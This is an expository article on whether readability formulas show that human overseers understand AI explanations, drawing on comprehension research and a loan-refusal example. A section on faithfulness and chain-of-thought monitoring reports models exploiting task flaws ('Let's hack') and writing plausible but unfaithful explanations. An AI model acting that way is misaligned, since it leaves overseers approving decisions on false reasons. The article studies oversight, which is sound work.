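# Readability scores and human overseers' understanding of AI explanations

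## What readability scores count, and what an overseer has to understand

A readability formula predicts how hard a text will be to read from countable features, usually sentence length and word length. Rudolf Flesch developed the best-known one in the early 1940s, during his doctoral research at Columbia University, and published the version still in use in *A new readability yardstick* (1948). In 1975 a team working for the US Navy adapted it to give its result as a school grade. Free software now computes both scores, and people who build AI systems have started to use it on the text those systems write.

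An overseer is someone who must judge whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. For example, a bank might use an AI system that reads loan applications and refuses some of them, with a credit officer who must approve or reject each refusal. The system writes an explanation for each refusal, a sentence or two giving the reason, and the officer bases her decision mostly on that.

An overseer's employer would like to know that she understands what she approves. Testing her takes her time and someone to write the questions, while a short script can compute readability scores for a million explanations overnight with no reader involved. This is attractive when there is so much to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before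 any of it becomes too hard for an expert, and that approval without comprehension is meaningless. They also point out that article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, but is vague about how much they must understand. A readability score would be a convenient measure, and some researchers already use one. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) measures the brevity of a robot's explanations by their word count and their clarity by their Flesch score.

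### The two formulas

Both formulas use the same two averages, words per sentence and syllables per word:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Flesch-Kincaid grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A higher Reading Ease means an easier text. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, lists average scores for familiar American reading matter: 92 for comics, 52 for *Time* magazine, 10 for a standard car insurance policy and minus 6 for the Internal Revenue Code. He set the minimum for plain English at 60. In the grade formula, a higher number means a harder text. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) produced that formula in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* by refitting Flesch's two averages to Navy personnel's results on comprehension tests.

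Flesch argued that such crude counts of words and syllables should work because they measure the "mental work" ahead of the reader. In his account, a reader keeps the ideas of a sentence in suspense until the punctuation allows a final meaning, so a longer sentence means more to hold. A word like "unmistakably", with its prefixes and suffixes, also gives the mind more to deal with than "take". The counts are a reasonable guess at effort, but they do not measure whether the text is true.

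Now suppose the bank's system might produce either of these explanations for the same refusal:

(a) "The model denied the loan because the income was low. The debt was not high."

(b) "The model denied the loan because the debt was high. The income was not low."

The two explanations give opposite reasons but get the same scores. Each has 15 words in 2 sentences (7.5 words per sentence) and 19 syllables (about 1.267 per word). Each therefore has a Reading Ease of 206.835 − 7.613 − 107.160 = 92.1, about the level of comics, and a grade of 2.925 + 14.947 − 15.59 = 2.3.

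This tie does not depend on rounding or on the choice of formula. The two texts contain the same fifteen words in a different order, so any measure that averages over single words, such as word length or word frequency, also gives them the same score. A faulty syllable counter would make the same mistakes on both. Such faults do matter when the texts use different words. In *CANVAS* (2026), a study of AI-written captions for works of art, 18 of 150 Reading Ease scores changed on recomputation, one by 6.72 points, because of how software split words at apostrophes. The same study describes the score as coarse for texts of two or three sentences, which is the length of many explanations. Counting rules also differ for numbers. Flesch's rules count "1918" as one syllable, while Kincaid and colleagues count it as pronounced, which gives four. This difference can affect the score of an explanation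 of a loan decision, which may well contain many amounts.

Punctuation affects the score considerably. Replacing the first full stop in (a) with a comma and the word "but" turns the text into a single 16-word sentence. Its Reading Ease falls to 84.8 and its grade rises from 2.3 to 5.4, whereas reversing the reason does not change the grade. Kincaid and colleagues knew about this weakness and remarked that a writer can fairly easily cut sentences in two when a formula includes sentence length. The 2.3 should not be taken literally either. Flesch's own conversion table places a score of 92 at fifth grade, and the Navy team was not very concerned about the fit below eighth grade because most Navy reading matter was harder than that.

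### Five things a good score might seem to show

Someone who sees "92" beside an explanation could take it as evidence of any of the following:

1. Surface simplicity: the words and sentences are short.
2. Ease of reading: a reader gets through the text quickly, without going back over it.
3. Text comprehension: the reader knows what the text states and what follows from it, and can answer questions about it.
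4. Model understanding: the reader holds correct beliefs about why the AI system produced its output.
5. A right decision: the overseer approves what deserves approval and rejects what does not.

The formulas measure surface simplicity. Everything further down the list must be inferred from that, and the pair of loan examples shows how the inference can fail at each point.

Readability scores measure surface simplicity, which can differ from ease of reading. Shuffling the first sentence of (a) into "Low the because model was loan income the denied the" leaves the score at 92.1, though nobody could read the result comfortably. A bad score can also mislead. "Total monthly obligations exceeded forty percent of verified income" has a Reading Ease of 0.3, far below Flesch's insurance policy, but a credit officer would probably take it in at a glance.

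The formulas are unreliable on real prose as well as on shuffled words. In *Surprisal Takes It All*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) used eye-tracking records of adults reading 30 *Guardian* articles, each in an original and a simplified version. For every pair of matching sentences, they compared the change in a readability score with changes in reading speed, how long readers' eyes rested on words, how many words they skipped and how often they looked back. The established formulas were moderate to poor predictors of these changes. Plain averages of word length, word frequency or surprisal (how unexpected each word is, given the words before it) tended to do better. The researchers argue that this is partly because the formulas' developers fitted them to answers on comprehension tests, a criterion that Flesch himself thought second best.

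Ease of reading does not guarantee comprehension either. The credit officer, who has a long queue, reads (a) easily in a few seconds but takes it to mean "low income, high debt", because she saw the words "debt" and "high" and missed the "not" between them. An eye-tracker would record a smooth, fast reading, but asking her about the debt would reveal the mistake.

### Wording, propositions and situations

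Comprehension also has depths, and a question can test one without touching another. The standard account is that of the psychologist Walter Kintsch, who distinguished three levels at which a reader may hold on to a text. One is the wording. Another is the textbase, meaning the propositions that the text states and the links between them. The deepest is the situation model, a mental picture of what the text describes, which the reader builds by adding knowledge of her own. ("Model" here has nothing to do with AI.)

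Kintsch and Rawson, in *Comprehension*, illustrate the difference with a passage explaining that blood flows down from the heart's atria into its ventricles through valves, which open only one way, like trapdoors. A reader who forms a correct textbase can repeat this and report that the passage was about valves. But unless she also recalls where the chambers are in relation to one another, she cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works, and in Kintsch and Rawson's view she has not really understood the text.

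*Sentence Memory* (Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues, 1990) analysed an experiment that measured the levels separately. Susan Zimny, one of the team, wrote 18 short texts about everyday events such as going to the cinema. After reading, people judged whether test sentences had appeared in the text. These were original sentences, paraphrases, inferences that readers would reliably draw, new sentences that suited the topic, and new sentences unrelated to it. Accepting original sentences more readily than paraphrases shows memory for the wording. Accepting paraphrases more readily than inferences shows memory for what the text stated, and accepting inferences more readily than new sentences that suit the topic shows a grasp of the situation. Memory for wording appeared only on the immediate test. Memory for the stated propositions began strong and weakened, though some remained after four days,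 and memory for the situation stayed high throughout. Kintsch and colleagues acknowledge that forgetting depends on the material and the task, so the four-day figure should not be applied to credit files. The important finding for an overseer is that the levels are separate.

With explanation (a), the officer could show memory for wording by picking out the sentence she had read, and a grasp of the textbase by naming low income as the stated reason. To show that she understood the situation, she would have to say what would probably have happened if the same applicant, with the same debt, had earned twice as much. A reader of (a) should expect a much better chance of approval, while a reader of (b) has no particular reason to expect one. Answering well requires some knowledge of lending, which the formulas don't take into account because they give a text the same score whoever reads it.

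### From the text to the system

The officer can understand the text at all three of Kintsch's levels and still be wrong about the AI system, because the levels concern only the text and the situation it describes. Suppose that the applicant's income was low and the debt was not high, but the system refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. The officer checks both figures against the file and finds them correct. Only the causal claim in (a) is false, and no document in the file contains evidence about what caused the refusal.

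In this case, (a) lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness must be kept separate from readability and from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst thing the judge could get. They argue that careful reading can't protect the judge, because a person who understood the program well enough to tell whether its explanation was faithful would not have needed the explanation. They also cite evidence that even experts trust such explanations too much.

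The problem extends to the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text that many current models write before they answer. Overseers have good reason to read it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) report that models which exploit flaws in their tasks often write down the intention first, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". They also argue that today's models have to use the trace as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, so at least some of the real reasoning must pass through it. Even so, they call traces incomplete representations of that reasoning. Weighing an income against a debt is not a difficult task, and Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that when a task is too simple, the trace may be a rationalisation with no connection to the computation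 behind the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written reasoning, and as unfaithful when some of that influence bypasses the writing, however sensible it seems.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a naturally occurring counterpart to the loan pair. In its trace for a competition geometry problem, a model twice stopped to check for errors, first in the problem setup and later in the coordinates of point A. The two passages look equally important. Du and colleagues restarted the model repeatedly from points along the trace and counted how often it still reached its original answer, which was correct. The check on the setup made no difference, while the check on point A raised the chance of reaching that answer from about 52% to about 94%. When other language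 models were asked to pick out the influential steps from the text alone, the capable ones beat a simple baseline but stayed well short of the best achievable result. The experiment did not test human judges, so it does not settle how well a human overseer would do. But it suggests that some of the information is missing from the text, in which case reading more carefully would not recover it.

### From understanding to a right decision

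Suppose that (a) is faithful and the officer correctly believes that the system refused the loan because of the low income. She can still decide wrongly. The system may have read a monthly salary as a yearly one. Or the applicant may have a guarantor who, under the bank's rules, makes up for the low income. In either case, an officer who checks only the explanation approves a refusal she should have rejected, even though she understands why the system made it.

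A credit officer can at least open the file and redo the assessment. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully produce or check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues quote a 2022 definition by Bowman and colleagues, which refers to systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The judge can also be an AI system, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes techniques that less capable systems might use to oversee more capable ones. These judges have less chance than the credit officer of redoing the work, so they depend more on what the system writes about it.

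An overseer who understands an explanation can still decide wrongly, and correct decisions do not prove that the overseer understood. If the bank's system is correct nine times in ten, an officer who approves all its decisions without reading anything will also be correct nine times in ten. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a less obvious case, an imaginary system that claims to explain each answer by highlighting the parts of the input that mattered. It actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false.

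## How well readability formulas predict comprehension test scores

Most developers of readability formulas fitted them to comprehension tests, so it is fairest to judge the formulas on how well they predict text comprehension. An overseer needs to understand more than the text, as the loan example showed. But a score that poorly predicts whether readers can answer questions about a text is unlikely to predict well whether they understand the system that wrote it. Researchers have compared scores with readers' test results for about a century, mostly using schoolchildren and military recruits.

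### How developers fit a formula

To build a readability formula, a developer takes a sample of passages and counts features of each one, such as words per sentence and syllables per word. She also obtains a separate measure of each passage's difficulty, called the criterion, which might be a group's average test score or a school grade that a publisher chose. Multiple regression then finds the weights for the counts and a constant that together minimise the sum of the squared errors in predicting the criterion across the sample. The 0.39, 11.8 and 15.59 in the Flesch-Kincaid formula came from a calculation like this. The formula can then predict the difficulty of a new text from its counts alone, without testing any readers.

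Researchers usually report how well a formula predicts comprehension scores as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 when one predicts the other perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variance, or spread, in comprehension scores that the formula accounts for, so a formula with a correlation of .7 accounts for about half the variance.

A readability formula's close fit to its criterion means little if the criterion measures difficulty poorly. Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018), in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*, distinguish how well the equation predicts the criterion from how well the criterion measures the difficulty readers actually have. They cite George Klare, who spent his career on these formulas and concluded that a formula can never be more accurate than its criterion. The regression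 has no other information about difficulty. Random errors in the criterion do limited harm because they tend to cancel out over many passages, but systematic errors bias the formula's weights. If a publisher had graded passages partly by sentence length, a formula containing sentence length would fit those grades very well without showing how difficult readers find the passages.

### From practice exercises to deleted words

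Lively and Pressey used a subjective ranking of 16 texts as the criterion for the first formula, in 1923. According to *Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986), Vogel and Washburne took 700 books that 37,000 children said they had liked, and set each book's level by the standard reading test scores of the children who liked it. Their 1928 formula correlated .85 with these levels. In 1934 Dale and Tyler tested readers on the passages themselves, asking 800 adults to read short texts about health and pick the best and worst of five conclusions.

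This was expensive, and from 1939 most researchers used a cheaper criterion, the McCall-Crabbs *Standard Test Lessons in Reading*. These short school exercises came with grade placements, so a developer could fit a formula to them without testing anyone, as Flesch did for his 1948 Reading Ease formula. But *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) points out that the lessons were only practice exercises, which their makers never intended as measures of comprehension or text difficulty. McCall told a researcher named Stevens, in an interview for an article published in 1980, that any data behind the grade placements had been neither extensive nor checked for reliability. He also said he had not known that anyone was using the lessons to build readability formulas. The data were not precise enough to justify the three decimal places in Flesch's constant of 206.835.

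By the mid-1960s critics were objecting to formulas that no one had fitted to readers' performance, and researchers turned to the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor had introduced in 1953. The tester deletes words from a passage at regular intervals, often every fifth word, and readers try to fill in the blanks. Only the original word counts as correct, though misspellings are accepted. John Bormuth, who did the most thorough work with the method, preferred it to comprehension questions because the cloze tester doesn't choose what to ask, whereas scores on comprehension questions depend on who wrote them. For example, a credit officer who has read the bank's explanation could easily answer "Was the income low?" but might struggle with "What would have happened if the applicant had earned twice as much?", even though the text is the same.

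Kincaid and colleagues combined cloze with a standard reading test when they refitted Flesch's formula for the Navy. They tested 531 enlisted personnel at four technical schools, most of whom had served less than six months. Each person first took the reading test, which gave their reading level as a school grade, and then filled in blanks in nine of 18 passages from Navy training manuals. The researchers assigned a passage to a grade if half the people reading at that grade filled in at least 35% of its blanks correctly. They chose 35% because earlier research had found it comparable to 75% on multiple-choice questions. So a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 9 predicts that about half of people reading at a ninth-grade level would fill in at least 35% of the blanks correctly.

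The Navy report lists the measured and predicted grades of all 18 passages but gives no correlation for the Flesch-Kincaid formula. The correlation calculated from those grades is about .75, which means the formula explains about 56% of the variance. The average error is 2.1 grades. Kincaid and colleagues describe readability formulas as accurate only to within one grade, yet 13 of their 18 predictions miss by more than that. Predictions for new passages would normally be worse, because they fitted the formula to these 18.

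The formula put a passage on when to salute at grade 9.3, but readers' test results put it at 5.8. It put a passage on the construction of fibre rope at 11.8, but the test results put it at 16.1. Prior knowledge may explain both errors, since the recruits were presumably familiar with saluting by then and knew little about how rope is made.

Cloze is also an imperfect measure of understanding. One of the words missing from the Navy's passage on pipe repairs was the "of" in "a piece of sheet metal", which any fluent reader of English could supply without knowing what the metal was for. In 1982 Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin put the sentences of their texts in random order and found no significant difference in cloze scores, which suggests that cloze may not measure much beyond understanding of single sentences. Cunningham and colleagues reply that the experiment may be flawed, because other research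 had found that making a text less cohesive harms readers who know little about its topic but helps those who know a lot. Scrambling could therefore have lowered one group's scores and raised the other's, leaving the average unchanged. This explanation is possible, but it doesn't show that cloze measures understanding of a whole text.

How well the formulas predict comprehension also depends on the test. Correlations have usually been in the .80s for cloze (fill-in-the-blank) tests and nearer .70 for multiple-choice questions. Cunningham and colleagues favour the explanation that question writers add noise. It could also be that cloze tests reward knowledge of vocabulary and grammar, which is close to what the formulas count, while questions depend more on understanding the meaning. Which explanation is right matters for oversight because an overseer's job is much more like answering questions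 than filling in blanks.

### Flesch-Kincaid on 330 school passages

Bormuth's 1969 data provide a stricter test than the Navy's. He took 330 passages of about 110 words from texts in ten subject areas, ranging from the first years of school to university level. Each passage came in five versions, with the deletions starting one word later each time, so that every word was deleted in one version. About 2,600 pupils in grades 4 to 12 in the suburbs of Minneapolis completed 94,050 tests. A passage's difficulty was the average proportion of correct answers over all its words. These averages seem reliable even though the passages were short, because they correlated .98 with averages from longer extracts of 32 of the same texts, which Bormuth later tested on different pupils.

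Cunningham and colleagues ran all 330 passages through the Flesch-Kincaid formula and through Lexile, a commercial tool based on word frequency and sentence length that is used in school testing across the United States. The Flesch-Kincaid grade correlated −.76 with the average cloze score, accounting for 57% of the variance, and Lexile correlated −.70, accounting for 49%. The correlations are negative because harder texts get higher readability scores and lead to fewer correct answers. Based on earlier cloze results, the researchers had expected correlations of at least .80 in magnitude for both tools, and they concluded that both may lack adequate validity for the decisions schools now base on them.

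Lexile's developers had reported a correlation of .97 when they set the weights of their equation. Their criterion was a set of one-sentence summaries, each with a missing word and four choices to fill it. They had first discarded 138 of the 400 items as "misfitting". The gap between .97 and .70 suggests how much a reported correlation can depend on the criterion.

The weights in a formula also depend on the passages used to fit it. When Cunningham and colleagues refitted the Flesch-Kincaid formula to Bormuth's data, sentence length received only about half as much weight, relative to syllables, as the Navy team had given it. In the Navy's own data, adding sentence length to a word count raised the variance explained by a close relative of the Flesch formula from about 42% to 58%, but the Navy had only 18 passages, compared with Bormuth's 330. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence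 how much harder the loan explanation becomes when a comma replaces a full stop.

A correlation of −.76 is still respectable, but it weakens when the texts being compared are meant for the same level of schooling. The table gives the results for each level. Its last column, explained below, gives the correlation to expect if the narrower spread of scores were the only change.

| Level of the texts | Passages | Average Flesch-Kincaid grade | Spread (standard deviation) | Correlation with cloze scores | Correlation expected from the spread alone |
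|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–3 | 75 | 4.1 | 2.7 | −.54 | −.59 |
| Grades 4–6 | 72 | 6.6 | 2.7 | −.42 | −.59 |
| Grades 7–9 | 80 | 8.5 | 2.7 | −.44 | −.59 |
| Grades 10–12 | 70 | 11.8 | 3.6 | −.45 | −.70 |
| University | 33 | 12.9 | 4.0 | −.76 | −.73 |

Within each school level, the formula explains between 18% and 29% of the variance. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn against using either tool to rank texts by difficulty within a grade band below university.

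University texts are the exception, with a correlation as high as for the whole collection, probably partly because these texts had the widest spread of scores. There were also only 33 of them, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about .56 to .88. No university students took part, so the result shows only that the formula predicted which university texts school pupils would find hardest. It may not apply to the many AI explanations that professionals read at work, because a credit officer, for example, may have quite different difficulties.

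The formula was also used to predict each passage's original level. It was correct for 41% of passages and placed 97% of the university texts too low. This underplacement is partly an artefact of regression, which pulls predictions towards the average and so tends to place the hardest texts too low. But the average scores for grades 10–12 and for university are only 1.1 grades apart, with a spread of about four grades within each, so no cut-off could have separated them well.

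### Why a narrow range weakens prediction

The drop within school levels has a partly mathematical explanation, known as range restriction. Set the variance of the criterion across the full collection at 1. The formula accounts for r² of it, and 1 − r² is left over. Now keep only texts whose scores are closer together, and let u be their spread (the standard deviation) divided by the full spread. The part that the formula accounts for shrinks to r²u², while the leftover part stays as it was. The new correlation is the square root of the formula's share of the new total:

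r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = .76 and half the original spread in readability scores (u = .5), the correlation falls to .38 / √(0.4224 + 0.1444), or about .50. The share of variance explained falls from 58% to 25% because the texts differ less in what the formula measures, even though the formula is exactly as accurate about any given text as before.

The table's figures imply a spread of about 4.3 grades across all 330 passages, and the last column applies the equation to each school level. The narrower spread of scores explains most of the drop in correlation in grades 1–3, but much less of it from grade 4 to grade 12. In grades 10–12, the scores were almost as spread out as in the whole collection, but the correlation was −.45, while the equation gives −.70. The equation assumes that the texts were selected by their readability scores, but sorting them by school level also makes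 them more alike in subject matter and in the knowledge they require. This seems to remove something else that had helped the formula predict comprehension.

A set of AI explanations will often have a narrow range. If one system writes every refusal letter for a bank, following the same instructions, most of the letters will be similar in length and style. If their Flesch-Kincaid grades have a standard deviation of one grade, u is about .23, and a correlation of .76 in a broad collection falls to about .26, or 7% of the variance. The range would be narrower still if the developers had told the system to keep every explanation at an eighth-grade level. Two drafts of the same explanation are also likely to have similar grades. The range would be wide in a collection that included one-line refusals, insurance contracts and reasoning traces several thousand words long, and a formula might well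 put those texts in a sensible order.

The figure of .26 is only an illustration. Letters that are all about loans might also vary less in ways a formula cannot detect, which would raise the correlation again. Bormuth's school levels suggest that this cannot be relied on.

### Averages and individual readers

All the correlations so far use a group's average score. Anderson and Davison argue that this is the wrong statistic for most people who use the formulas, since a teacher or librarian is usually choosing a text for particular readers. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, and therefore most of the variation that the formulas fail to predict.

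Averaging scores across readers can greatly increase the share of variance a formula explains, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose individual cloze scores have a variance of 100 units. Differences between passages account for 17 units, and the other 83 come from differences between readers, how well each reader's knowledge suits the topic, and luck. A formula that accounts for 10 of the 17 units explains 10% of the variance in individual scores. If each passage's score is instead the average of 285 completed tests, the number Bormuth had for each passage, the 83 units shrink to 83/285, or about 0.3, and the total variance falls to 17.3. The same formula then explains 10 of the 17.3 units, or 58%.

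Anderson and Davison's own estimate is similar. They wrote that they would not be surprised if the best formulas explained, say, 10% of the variance in individual scores instead of 80% of the variance in grade-level averages. This was a conjecture, and they said the research remained to be done.

They cite two studies as evidence for the gap. In Bormuth's 1966 study, features of the texts explained 80% to 85% of the variance. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated it in 1975 with seventh-graders reading texts suitable for their grade, the figure was 20% to 40%. This difference does not isolate the effect of averaging, because Rodriguez and Hansen also narrowed the range of texts. By the equation above, cutting the spread to between a quarter and two fifths of the original would by itself produce a fall of that size. The argument about averaging is mathematically sound, but the two studies are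 better evidence about range restriction.

There is more direct evidence that differences between readers affect comprehension. Anderson and Davison cite a 1986 study by Sticht and colleagues in which Navy personnel with good technical knowledge of the Navy could comprehend Navy texts five grades harder, on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, than personnel with poor knowledge could. Five grades is more than the standard deviation of Bormuth's collection. Interest also matters. In four experiments with more than 400 third- and fourth-graders, other children's ratings of how interesting a sentence was explained over thirty times as much of the variance in recall as its readability did. An officer reading her two-hundredth refusal of the day may therefore read less well than she could, whatever the text's grade level.

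Anderson and Davison think background knowledge also explains why word difficulty predicts comprehension as well as it does. They describe an experiment in which Indians and Americans read a letter about an Indian wedding. Only two words, "sari" and "dhoti", would have been unfamiliar to the Americans, and neither was important to the text. But a test on those two words would have predicted very well who understood the letter, because it would have identified the people who knew about Indian weddings. On this view, long and rare words are mostly a sign that a text is about something unfamiliar. A formula could then predict difficulty across many topics even if the words themselves caused little of it, and replacing the words would not help much. Researchers have tested this directly by rewriting texts.

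Klare and Jeanne Chall, another leading readability scholar, defended the formulas. According to Anderson and Davison, both took the evidence to show that vocabulary and sentence complexity account for a large share of the differences in how well people understand texts. Both also acknowledged that formulas miss style, organisation and the reader's knowledge, which matter too, and that simplifying words and sentences does not reliably improve comprehension. Researchers in this tradition advised against using formulas to revise texts or to assess unusual material such as poetry or mathematics, and told users to treat the scores as rough predictions. A correlation of .70 seemed good enough for a teacher choosing books for a class.

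This is a reasonable defence of a modest use of formulas. If a bank wants to know which of two very different letter templates a large group of officers will find easier on average, the group average is the right statistic and a formula may help. But the defence does not justify treating a score as evidence that one officer understood one explanation, because Anderson and Davison's objection applies in full to individuals.

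Klare's own review was also less favourable to the formulas than the correlations from fitting suggest. Bruce and colleagues report that in 1976 he collected 65 studies that had tested formulas against independent measures such as reading speed or comprehension. Only 39 found a positive relationship, and only half of those that measured comprehension did. Klare added that journals are more likely to report positive results than negative ones, so the true record may be worse. This count treats small and large studies alike, and a small study can easily miss a real relationship. Still, if a formula predicted comprehension strongly in most settings, more than half of the comprehension studies should have found a positive relationship.

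Bruce and colleagues also list conditions for relying on a formula, including that the readers resemble those in the validation study and that the writer was not trying to satisfy the formula. AI explanations for overseers could easily fail both. The Flesch-Kincaid weights come from Navy recruits who read human-written manuals in 1974, and a developer can instruct an AI system to write for a high score.

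### Eye movements and health texts

Recent studies have tested the formulas on adults reading modern prose. Gruteke Klein and colleagues enlarged their eye-tracking study and retitled it *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* for the version accepted in July 2026. It now covers 638 readers, including 360 native English speakers and 278 non-native speakers. On average, about 106 people read the original version of each paragraph and another 106 read the simplified version.

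The researchers again compared changes in readability score with changes in reading ease between the two versions. Both versions have nearly the same content, so a formula can't do well just by rating an article about finance as harder than one about pets. Native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified versions, and non-native speakers spent 32 milliseconds less. But the formulas were poor predictors of where these gains occurred, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant. Lexile and another commercial system were especially weak. Six large language models asked to estimate a grade level did no better as a group, and newer methods did no better than older ones.

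Surprisal was the best predictor overall. A word's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a language model assigns to it given the words before it. A probability of 1 in 2 gives a surprisal of 1 bit, and a probability of 1 in 32 gives 5 bits. Surprisal averaged 5.01 bits per word in the original articles and 4.77 in the simplified ones. Gruteke Klein and colleagues used a very small language model, with 70 million parameters, and got fairly similar results with 31 others.

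Range restriction may partly explain the formulas' weak results here too, since simplifying a paragraph changes its score much less than changing the topic would. It cannot be the whole explanation, because surprisal did better on the same pairs. The researchers also ran the usual comparison, across different texts without controlling for content. Correlations rose for most of the readability methods, most clearly for the traditional formulas, but stayed about the same for surprisal. This fits Anderson and Davison's suspicion that the formulas partly measure what a text is about.

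Surprisal depends on word order, so unlike the Flesch score it could differ between the two loan explanations that give opposite reasons, but the difference would only show which one was more predictable to the language model. The study also tested the measures only against ease of reading. Gruteke Klein and colleagues note that in several studies of adult native speakers, texts that differed substantially in reading ease produced negligible differences in comprehension scores. The texts were all news articles that language teachers had simplified by intuition, so the results may not apply to technical explanations.

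*Parallel Corpus Analysis of Text and Audio Comprehension* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of how well 487 people recruited online understood health information. The 716 texts ranged from medical journal articles to instructions for patients. Participants either read a text or heard a synthetic voice read it aloud, then rated its difficulty, answered two multiple-choice and two true-or-false questions, and wrote down what they could remember.

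The readability formulas were unrelated to how well people answered the questions or how much they remembered, but they did correlate with how difficult people thought a written text was. For SMOG, a formula popular for health material, the correlation with perceived difficulty was .33, which accounts for about 11% of the variance. Text length was a little more informative, since people recalled less from longer texts.

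The null result is uncertain because either of two flaws in the test could have hidden a real relationship between the scores and comprehension. The test had only four questions, and people can get true-or-false questions right by guessing. ChatGPT also wrote the questions for each text separately, so harder texts may have received easier questions, the problem that led Bormuth to choose cloze. But the same people rated the difficulty of the same texts, and the scores had some relationship to those ratings. An employer who relied on such a score might learn a little about how hard her officers would find an explanation, but nothing about whether they had understood it.

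## Experiments that rewrote texts to score as easier

Lowering a text's grade may not help anyone understand it, even though readability scores predict average comprehension moderately well across varied texts. Texts with low grades usually differ from harder ones in other ways. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, point out that a conscientious writer may use simple words and short sentences but also organise her material well and give examples. If readers benefit mainly from the organisation and examples, an editor who changes only the words and sentences will improve the score without helping them. Arya, Hiebert and Pearson suggest that long sentences may be hard because they carry more ideas, or more complex ones. Splitting such a sentence does not reduce the number or complexity of its ideas.

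To find out whether rewriting a text to score as easier helps readers, researchers can test comparable readers on each version. By 1963 George Klare could find only six studies that had changed word or sentence difficulty in a controlled way, and only one showed a benefit, from simpler vocabulary.

### Six grades easier

Duffy and U'Ren carried out a much larger test for the US Navy, with 1,169 male recruits in San Diego, mostly aged 17 to 20. They took eight passages from a standard reading test, one of about 600 words and the rest of about 200, and made three new versions of each. The first version replaced content words that were not on lists of familiar words. This changed 26% of the content words and cut the average length of those words from 3.18 syllables to 1.84. The second version used only simple sentences with no more than two phrases, which cut the average sentence from 21.3 words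 to 9.8. The third combined both changes, which lowered the average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 11.5 to 5.5.

Klare had argued that rewriting may not help readers who are highly motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. He also thought a rewrite had to simplify both words and sentences, enough to bring the text from above the readers' level to below it. Duffy and U'Ren set out to meet these conditions so that any benefit would be most likely to appear.

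In the first experiment, 230 recruits looked at the questions, read the passage at 100 words a minute and then answered. Simpler vocabulary raised the average score from 60.0% to 63.3%, but simpler sentences made no significant difference. The weaker half of the readers, who typically read at about a ninth-grade level, did slightly worse on the fully simplified passages than on the originals.

The second experiment gave 571 recruits the passage and questions together, but too little time to finish comfortably. Simpler vocabulary raised the weakest readers' scores from 26.0% to 30.7%, and again simpler sentences did not help. In the third, 124 recruits took a cloze test on two of the passages. Scores were only 1.5 percentage points higher on the fully simplified versions than on the originals, a difference that was not significant. With 31 recruits per version, this experiment could have missed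 a modest benefit, but its result agrees with those of the larger experiments.

Only the fourth experiment found a gain that Duffy and U'Ren considered large enough to matter. In it, 244 recruits read each passage without knowing the questions and then answered from memory. Simpler vocabulary raised the weaker readers' scores by 13%, while the better readers gained almost nothing. Simpler sentences had no significant effect on either group. The fully simplified version helped the weaker readers less than the version with only simpler words, although the formula put it 4.6 grades lower. Some of the gain may have come from the questions, whose vocabulary Duffy and U'Ren had simplified to match the passages.

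The fifth experiment was a reanalysis of the first and fourth. Within each version, it correlated the grades of the eight passages with the number of questions recruits answered correctly.

| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Correlation when recruits saw the questions first | Correlation when recruits answered from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 | −.70 | −.57 |
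| Simpler vocabulary | 22.0 | 10.1 | −.20 | −.07 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 | −.65 | −.68 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 | −.77 | −.84 |

Recruits tended to do worse on passages with higher grade levels, both among the eight originals and among the eight fully simplified passages. Yet lowering a passage by six grade levels hardly changed how well they understood it. The correlations are imprecise, since a correlation of −.70 from eight passages is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to −.94. But they make it unlikely that the questions were too poor to detect differences in difficulty.

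The scores were therefore somewhat useful for ranking passages that had all been treated the same way, but misleading for comparing an edited passage with its original. A bank would have the same problem as in the second case if it compared the scores of explanations from two AI systems and only one system had instructions to keep its reading grade low.

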